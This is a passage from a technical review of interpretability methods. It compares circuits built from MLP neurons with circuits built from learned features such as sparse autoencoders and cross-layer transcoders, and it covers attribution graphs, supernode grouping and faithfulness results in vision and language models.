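A greater limitation is that people can judge whether the pictures in a graph seem to belong together, but not whether the network uses the concepts or whether an edge represents real influence. A method that chose attractive but irrelevant images could do well in such a study.

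Other comparisons are weaker still. Cao and colleagues compare the properties of NeurFlow and the connectome in a table but don't test the two methods against each other. Kwon and colleagues include a similar table. These tables help readers choose a method for a particular purpose, but they are not evidence of which graph describes a network more accurately.

### Later experiments with learned features

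Newer work on vision increasingly uses dictionary features as concepts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares circuits of SAE features with circuits of neurons in three vision transformers, so it comes closest to testing the two kinds of node against each other. It works backwards from the last-layer features that matter most to the class. It scores edges with attribution patching, counting only the part of an earlier feature's effect that passes through the later one. It also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. The table gives faithfulness as a percentage, averaged over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 images.

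| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, simple method | 23.0 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, simple method | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features did much better than neurons in all three models. The scoring method also made a large difference. With the simple method, the neuron circuits in ViT were slightly worse than random ones, so a comparison that used only that method would have exaggerated the advantage of features. Removing the circuits was less informative because removing even random circuits eliminated 78% to 90% of the measured behaviour.

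The SAEs take the residual stream as input, so the "neurons" in the comparison appear to be individual coordinates of that stream, which are not neurons in the sense used here. The experiment is good evidence that SAE features make better nodes than residual-stream coordinates, but it doesn't show that they are better nodes than MLP neurons, and it doesn't test groups of neurons.

The researchers and 16 non-experts also looked at pictures of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The features also showed that ViT associated freight cars with graffiti. Removing such misleading features in seven classes made the model better at distinguishing the real objects from images containing only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

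In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on CLIP with features that can contribute to several later layers. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Contributions from only four of the 12 layers were enough to recover the original model's accuracy. Two of the connectome's creators have also moved to learned features in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues), which uses cross-layer transcoders to find circuits that two vision models share.

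In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) focus on edges, arguing that a list of important neurons does not show how information travels between them. Their method removes connections in vision transformers one at a time, replacing each signal with the one produced when the object is painted out of the image. They compare it with random edges and two gradient-based methods, and report circuits up to ten times sparser than those found by earlier approaches. The nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, so the experiment can't show how to group neurons within an MLP.

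None of these experiments compares NeurFlow, granular circuits and the connectome on the same network. Learned features have the strongest results so far, but researchers have not tested them against well-chosen groups of MLP neurons in vision models.

### Graphs that change with the images

All these methods depend on the images used to build the graph. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, warn that replacing a few images with similar ones can substantially change a circuit. Their remedy is to build the circuit many times, each time deleting a random selection of the images. A neuron enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If each image has a probability $p$ of deletion, the decision about that neuron is guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive up to

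$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements. For example, with $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the result is 5.

On images that differed from those used to find the circuits, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits while using up to 41% fewer neurons. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the procedure kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds.

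The procedure works with any method that decides whether to include each neuron or edge, so one could apply it to granular circuits or to the neurons that NeurFlow selects. Applying it to the connectome would be harder because k-means creates new clusters in each run, whereas a channel such as 861 stays the same. One would first have to match clusters across runs, for example by deciding which cluster in one run corresponds to a "wheel" cluster in another.

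## Building circuits from learned features in language models

Dictionary features avoid the connectome's problem of clusters that change from run to run. Once researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, each feature represents the same direction in every graph they build with it. They can score features and draw edges between them with the same gradient methods they use for neurons.

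### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* applied this idea to Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. The researchers trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They kept the part of each activation that its SAE misses as a separate term:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. This equation is exact, so rewriting the model in this form does not change its output. Features and error terms both become nodes. An error node is a whole vector with no label, but including it shows how much of the behaviour the features do not explain. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, so even a small remainder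 can carry information the model depends on.

The researchers scored each node with ten steps of integrated gradients, using a counterfactual prompt as the baseline, and kept nodes whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. They applied a separate threshold to edges. For an edge between residual-stream features in neighbouring layers, they subtracted the influence that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between. If one feature changes another by 0.8 in total, and 0.3 of that passes through an MLP feature, the direct edge represents the remaining 0.5.

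One circuit determines the verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause about the managers. Attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where later features promote the matching verb form. The circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one. To keep the first circuit small enough to label by hand, the researchers set a high threshold that left 86 nodes. These nodes account for only about a fifth of the behaviour (faithfulness 0.21).

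In another experiment, the labels were accurate enough to help reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. The researchers trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features and, by inspecting them, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. They did this without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Setting those 55 features to zero raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 76.0%.

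*Sparse Feature Circuits* also found thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the tasks. Its pipeline clusters texts, whereas neuron community discovery clusters neurons. It selects tokens that Pythia-70M predicts correctly with high confidence, leaves out those the model could have copied from earlier in the text, and groups the rest by the model's activations or gradients. It then builds a circuit for each cluster.

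One cluster consisted of texts where the next word was "to". Its circuit contained two mechanisms, one for phrases such as "excited to" and one for phrases such as "asked us to". The clustering had therefore merged two computations that produce the same word, which was visible only in the circuit. The researchers describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an open problem, so producing thousands of them shows that the method scales but not that its results are accurate.

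### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE feature describes an activation at one point in the network. To find how it affects a later feature, one still has to get through the MLPs in between, which are nonlinear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, removed this obstacle with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

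$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big) \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features.

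A replacement model uses these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with ten million features chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the missing part of each MLP output as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation, two of the quantities that RelP holds constant. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms.

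### Edges, pruning and scores

With these quantities frozen, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. For example, sources with activations of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 contribute 1.5 and −0.4, for a total of 1.1. Token embeddings and error nodes also send edges to features, but error nodes receive none.

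Freezing attention keeps the edges linear but leaves out why the model attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the answer "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

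A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. As with neuron scores, taking absolute values hides which nodes suppress the answer.

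Two scores measure how much of the graph the error nodes account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence. Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% from tokens and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.76. A higher completeness score is better, unlike the circuit completeness defined earlier, for which lower is better.

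On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, which predict only their own layer's MLP output, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers the scores because pruned nodes count as errors. For example, one graph for an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55.

Cross-layer features also shorten the graph. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers. If this process also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents the model.

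### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, using 30 million features. In one case, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

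The graph shows a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut that operates alongside it. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the token "Austin".

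Each of these names refers to a group of features, which Lindsey and colleagues call a supernode. They inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

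They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the intermediate step than inhibition alone, because a general disturbance could stop the model from saying "Austin" but is unlikely to make it name the chosen state's capital. Some replacements that weren't US states required larger changes to the activations.

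### How people choose supernodes

Supernodes are groups of features, the counterpart of neuron groups, but people usually make them by hand for a single prompt. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later nodes.

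They have no fixed rule for grouping features into a supernode. They group features that activate in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges in the graph, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A supernode can also include polysemantic features. For example, a "Michael Jordan" supernode included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because its response to the name mattered on that prompt.

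This flexibility makes supernodes easier to read than groups based on a single measure of similarity, but it also lets the researcher's explanation influence which features are grouped together, so two people could draw different graphs from the same features. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were. They tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their edges, but neither method could produce all the groups they needed. Lindsey and colleagues limited the problem in their experiments by fixing the groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions.

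### Adding up the edges between supernodes

The edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is a weighted average over the members of $T$:

$$E(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $e_t$ (which Ameisen and colleagues call "frac_external") is evidently the share that comes from outside $t$'s own supernode.

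Suppose the "Texas" supernode has two features. The first gets 50% of its input from "Dallas" features and 50% from other supernodes, so $e = 1$. The second gets 20% from "Dallas" features, 20% from other supernodes and 60% from the first "Texas" feature, so $e = 0.4$. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" then has weight (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2)/(1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.41, compared with 0.35 for a simple average. The formula gives less weight to the second feature because it mostly amplifies a signal that has already reached the group.

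Because the formula averages over the receiving features, a larger receiving group does not automatically get a heavier edge, whereas in NeurFlow it can. The formula still adds up the contributions of the sending features, so splitting "Dallas" into two supernodes would divide its edge between them. The result is a share of the input to $T$, not the size of the effect on the answer.

### What interventions on supernodes test

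To test an edge, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activations in a supernode by a constant, often −1, and calculate the changed features' contributions to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the rest of the model, usually with the original attention patterns.

Some predicted effects are almost certain to appear. The direct effect of one feature on another is linear when attention is frozen, so the intervention largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Effects further downstream are the real test. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A and measuring C tests whether the second step exists in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

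The size of an effect is harder to interpret than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that reduced the output most. A supernode for saying a word whose second letter is A contained one feature and had only a minor effect at a strength of −1, but a visible one at −5. A supernode for saying a word beginning with D contained six features.

Even so, the graphs' predictions are often right. On the prompt "36+59=", inhibiting the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself and kept the original tens digit. But inhibiting the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself. Across 20 prompts for the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The local replacement model matched the original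 much less closely many layers after an intervention.

### Grouping by probe prompts

Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. In a method first released in November 2025, Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group the features automatically by testing them on new prompts:

1. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas".
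2. The method records where each feature in the graph peaks on every probe.
3. Fixed thresholds assign the feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relation, or promoting an upcoming word.
4. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

The probes can correct a wrong first guess about what a feature detects. One feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. Across the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labelled it "Say (capital)".

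For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human-made version with 21 features in five supernodes. But these scores depend on which features are in the subgraph, not on how they are grouped, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight supernodes would not change them.

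The swaps are a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state, city or capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the new capital. With Texas as the target, automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and human-labelled ones for 38. This difference is too small to show that either method is better. Swaps using random features, matched for number and layer, never succeeded. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the features for the other 49 states came from the automatic method in both conditions.

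The table extends the test to other pairs and other kinds of fact.

| Task | Pairs | Automatic supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, so the result for books is encouraging, but the result for painters shows how much success varies. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of supernodes and, if necessary, a range of strengths, then counted the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the gap between the columns is meaningful, even though the success rates would be lower with settings fixed in advance.

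Because the random features came from outside all the relevant supernodes, comparing against them mainly tests whether the method selects the right features. There is also some evidence for the divisions between supernodes, since changing the city, state and capital features together was the best option for only 15% of state pairs. Smaller combinations worked better for most of the others. A direct test of the divisions would keep the selected features but shuffle them between the city, state and capital groups.

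### Grouping by descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with about 585 features.

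They compared the results with human annotations on 15 graphs. A language model was given a supernode's description and had to identify which of ten features belonged to the supernode, or which five of ten texts activated it.

| Groups | Correct features | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

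The first test favours the automatic groups because the method sorts features by the same kind of description that the test uses. The second test uses actual texts and shows no difference between the automatic and human groups.

For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. However, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic. Patel and colleagues note that their method ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, so it groups features by similarity of meaning and can miss differences in what they do. The method also works on MLP neurons.

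When graphs take little effort to annotate, researchers can search for circuits that nobody had thought of. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and a language model chose ten for review, two of which were interesting. In one, a sentence about a highway ended with "the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

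### Circuits in image generators

Image generators such as FLUX.1 start with noise and refine it over several steps, while information passes between the image and the prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended circuit tracing to these models by giving each transcoder the current step as an extra input. Without this input, the transcoders for the prompt had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

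Each graph explains one feature at one position and step, not a whole image. Supernodes of two to six features often represent a concept. In some experiments, people compared images made with and without an intervention, without knowing which was which. Intervening on features chosen from a graph overcame the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active together. This is evidence for using influence edges rather than co-activation edges, at least when the aim is to control an output.

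Building a graph takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics card. The main case studies traced only the first 16 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1, although the interventions ran through the whole model. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so their examples don't show how often the method works.

### What learned features cost

Training the dictionary is the most compute-intensive part of the setup. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, would take about 210 hours for one with two million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for one with five million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Researchers can reuse a dictionary for any number of graphs, but each new model needs its own.

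The features still miss part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a "can't answer" feature is inactive because the model recognises a name, that inactivity may explain the model's behaviour, but the graph does not show it.

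Larger dictionaries reduce the error but can make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This problem, called feature splitting, became worse as the dictionary grew. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, leaving the general one to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Supernodes partly correct these problems by grouping related features, but different features may be active on another prompt, so a "Texas" supernode from one graph may not contain the right features for another.

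Even with this repair, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter.

A graph that held for all prompts would need edges that do not depend on the input. The transcoder's weights provide some, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often and how strongly they are active together:

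$$V_{ij}^{\text{corrected}} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

This made the connections of one example feature much easier to interpret. However, if one feature always prevents another from activating, the corrected weight between them is zero, because the two are never active together. The correction also makes some very small weights look important because the features are often active together, a problem that also occurs with neuron communities. Restricting the graph to a narrow subject worked better. Among features active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense without the correction, and features for pairs such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 fed into features for answers ending in 5.

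## What direct comparisons of neurons and learned features have found

Unlike MLP neurons, learned features need separate training and add error nodes to the graph, so they are worth using only if they produce smaller, more accurate or more readable graphs. Arora and colleagues tested whether they do by building circuits from both kinds of unit in the same model, with the same prompts and metrics.

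### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

The test uses four sets of sentence pairs from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In each pair, changing one noun between singular and plural changes which verb form is correct.

| Position of the verb | Original prompt | Verb | Changed prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
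| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each set, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. The features came from Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The researchers ranked the units by attribution score, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average activations, then repeated this for circuits of many sizes. They also included an SAE's error term in the circuit if it scored highly enough.

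Circuits built from MLP activations before the down-projection ($W_2$) were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. A neuron adds one fixed vector to that output, and the vector usually has some weight on most of Llama's 4,096 coordinates. If the weight were spread evenly, keeping 1% of the coordinates would preserve only a tenth of the vector's length. A circuit of output coordinates can therefore need thousands of nodes to capture the effect of a single neuron.

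With integrated gradients (IG), neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped the SAEs much less. It slightly improved circuits of MLP-output features and did not improve circuits of residual-stream features. Scoring both neurons and SAE features with IG therefore puts neurons at a disadvantage.

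These results depend on matched pairs of prompts. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts in a pair scores zero, so the pairing filters out everything unrelated to number. Few real behaviours come with such pairs, so Arora and colleagues selected circuits again using only the original prompts and a baseline of zero. Neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP again did better than IG. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the Gemma Scope SAEs, supported the same conclusions.

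The 200 neurons do only the MLPs' part of the task, because attention still runs normally in a circuit of MLP units. Grammatical agreement may also be an easy case for neurons, since grammar was one of the areas where Shilov and colleagues found a few communities that covered many prompts. The neurons also only matched one collection of SAEs, so a better dictionary might still outperform them.

### The state-capital circuit in neurons

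Lindsey and colleagues did the Dallas-to-Austin study with cross-layer transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues also repeated it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 similar questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They scored neurons by their contribution to the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, rather than explaining only the answer token. They excluded 12 neurons by hand.

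The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
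| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | One has the description "words ending in 'un'" |

The groups match those in the Haiku study, and Arora and colleagues call the match striking because the model and units are different. But they already knew which groups they were looking for, and they kept fewer than a tenth of the neurons. Some of the names also fit their groups loosely. For example, neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas.

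Steering gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction in ways that fit their names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no such effect, even though all six of its neurons had scored highly and had sensible descriptions. Other parts of the model may do the same job as these neurons, or the model may not need them for this question.

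The researchers varied the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On a majority of them, this alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the model first identifies the state and then uses this neuron to get to the capital. The swap of Texas for California in the Haiku study is stronger evidence for these two steps.

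Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit of 257 neurons is still too large for a person to understand. Good neuron circuits therefore increase the need for good neuron groups. The researchers consider clustering the neurons and automatically describing the clusters to be the main missing pieces, and have since built a pipeline called ADAG to do both.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

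If neurons and features give similar circuits, they may partly be the same thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) noticed that attribution graphs built from neurons and from transcoders often contained nearly identical nodes. The matching nodes responded to the same texts, promoted the same tokens and had similar connections.

To measure this, they needed an input direction for each neuron. That is not obvious in a gated MLP, where a neuron has two input vectors, $g$ and $u$, and an activation of $\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$. When $g \cdot x$ is large, SiLU barely changes it, so

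$$a \approx (g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((u+g)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((u-g)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

A neuron's activation is strongly positive only when the input is large along $u + g$, and strongly negative only when it is large along $u - g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one per sign, with separate input directions. They count a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

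Such matches can't be due to chance, because random directions in the residual stream are almost perpendicular. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also formed a separate cluster, and few features had similarities close to the threshold. Still, a similarity of 0.7 means only about half of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, so the feature need not be a copy of the neuron.

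Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Neuron features made up a small part of each dictionary but were on average more than ten times as active as other features, and they accounted for around half of all activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of the late-layer dictionary rose from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model, and their share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. The dictionaries were all the same size while the larger models had more neurons to match, so the increase in dictionary share doesn't show that larger models have cleaner neurons.

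In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activations in the first layers but over half by the middle of the model. Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. In the last third of the layers, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder except one, which has about 38%. The late layers of a transcoder graph are therefore already close to a neuron graph. In early layers the share is at most a third, and pruning the graph lowers it further.

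In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same tokens, so it isn't an exact substitute. How strongly the neuron fires predicts very well whether the feature will fire. Training a transcoder seems to put a threshold on many neurons, keeping their strong activations and discarding the weak ones.

### Which features come back after retraining

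A feature that appears in one training run but not the next may reflect the training more than the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of five sizes, each more than once with different random seeds, and counted the features that had a close match in another run. The table gives the share of each kind that recurred, calculated from their counts.

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features | Recurred | Other features that recurred | As a share of other features |
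|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | 2,200 | 9% |
| 65,000 | 10,200 | 94% | 3,400 | 6% |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 94% | 5,400 | 5% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 89% | 7,800 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 11,500 | 91% | 11,500 | 1% |

Neuron features are far more likely to recur than other features. Weighting features by how often they fire gives a similar result. At the largest size, features that recurred produced 82% of neuron-feature activations, compared with about 4% of activations from other features.

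In the largest dictionaries, however, slightly more of the recurring features did not match a neuron (11,500) than did (10,500), so Shabalin and Piotrowski go too far when they list as a finding that only neuron features recur. Something other than single neurons, in the MLP or the training text, must also lead separate runs to the same features.

Neuron features also made up a smaller share of activations in these transcoders (13% to 25%) than in the Gemma Scope transcoders for the same model. The training method evidently affects how much of the dictionary consists of neurons.

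Another test compared Jacobians. An MLP's Jacobian gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Suppose an MLP computes $y = 2x$ and the input is 1. A transcoder that always outputs 2 would match the MLP's output at that input, but its slope would be 0 instead of 2, so it would mispredict the effect of every intervention. In late layers, the 50 or so strongest neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. Within the transcoder, most of the match came from neuron features. The test favors neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Even so, the mismatch is a practical problem when drawing edges through the other features, because edges estimate how one unit responds to changes in another.

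The remaining features can be aligned more closely with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a training term that encouraged this alignment, and each resulting feature combined a few neurons, with little loss of accuracy. Such a feature is a weighted group of neurons, so the method is also a way to find neuron groups. None of the studies covered here has yet compared these groups with groups found by clustering.

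### Where each kind of unit does better

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on several other measures. They kept only the most active neurons on each token, usually about 50 per layer, so that both kinds of unit were sparse.

| Measure | Better unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence after replacing the MLPs | Neurons | Only after training a linear correction |
| Reconstruction of the MLP output | Transcoder features | Large gap |
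| Interpretability of the strongest activations | Neither | Similar scores |
| Interpretability over the full range | Transcoder features | Neurons fall noticeably behind |
| 113 text classification tasks | Neurons | Equal or better against all eight transcoders |
| Word pairs | Transcoder features | 75.6% against almost 0% |
| Replacement score with 10 to 100 active units | Depends | Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons; TopK transcoders do not |

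Keeping only the strongest neurons, without any correction, gives a larger error in the MLP output than predicting the average output every time. Part of the reason may be that dropped neurons can cancel kept ones. If the kept neurons contribute 5 and the dropped ones −4, the true output is 1 but the pruned MLP gives 5. If the cancellation always has this proportion, shrinking the pruned output to a fifth corrects it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to make corrections of this kind. The KL divergence from the original model then fell below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error stayed substantially higher.

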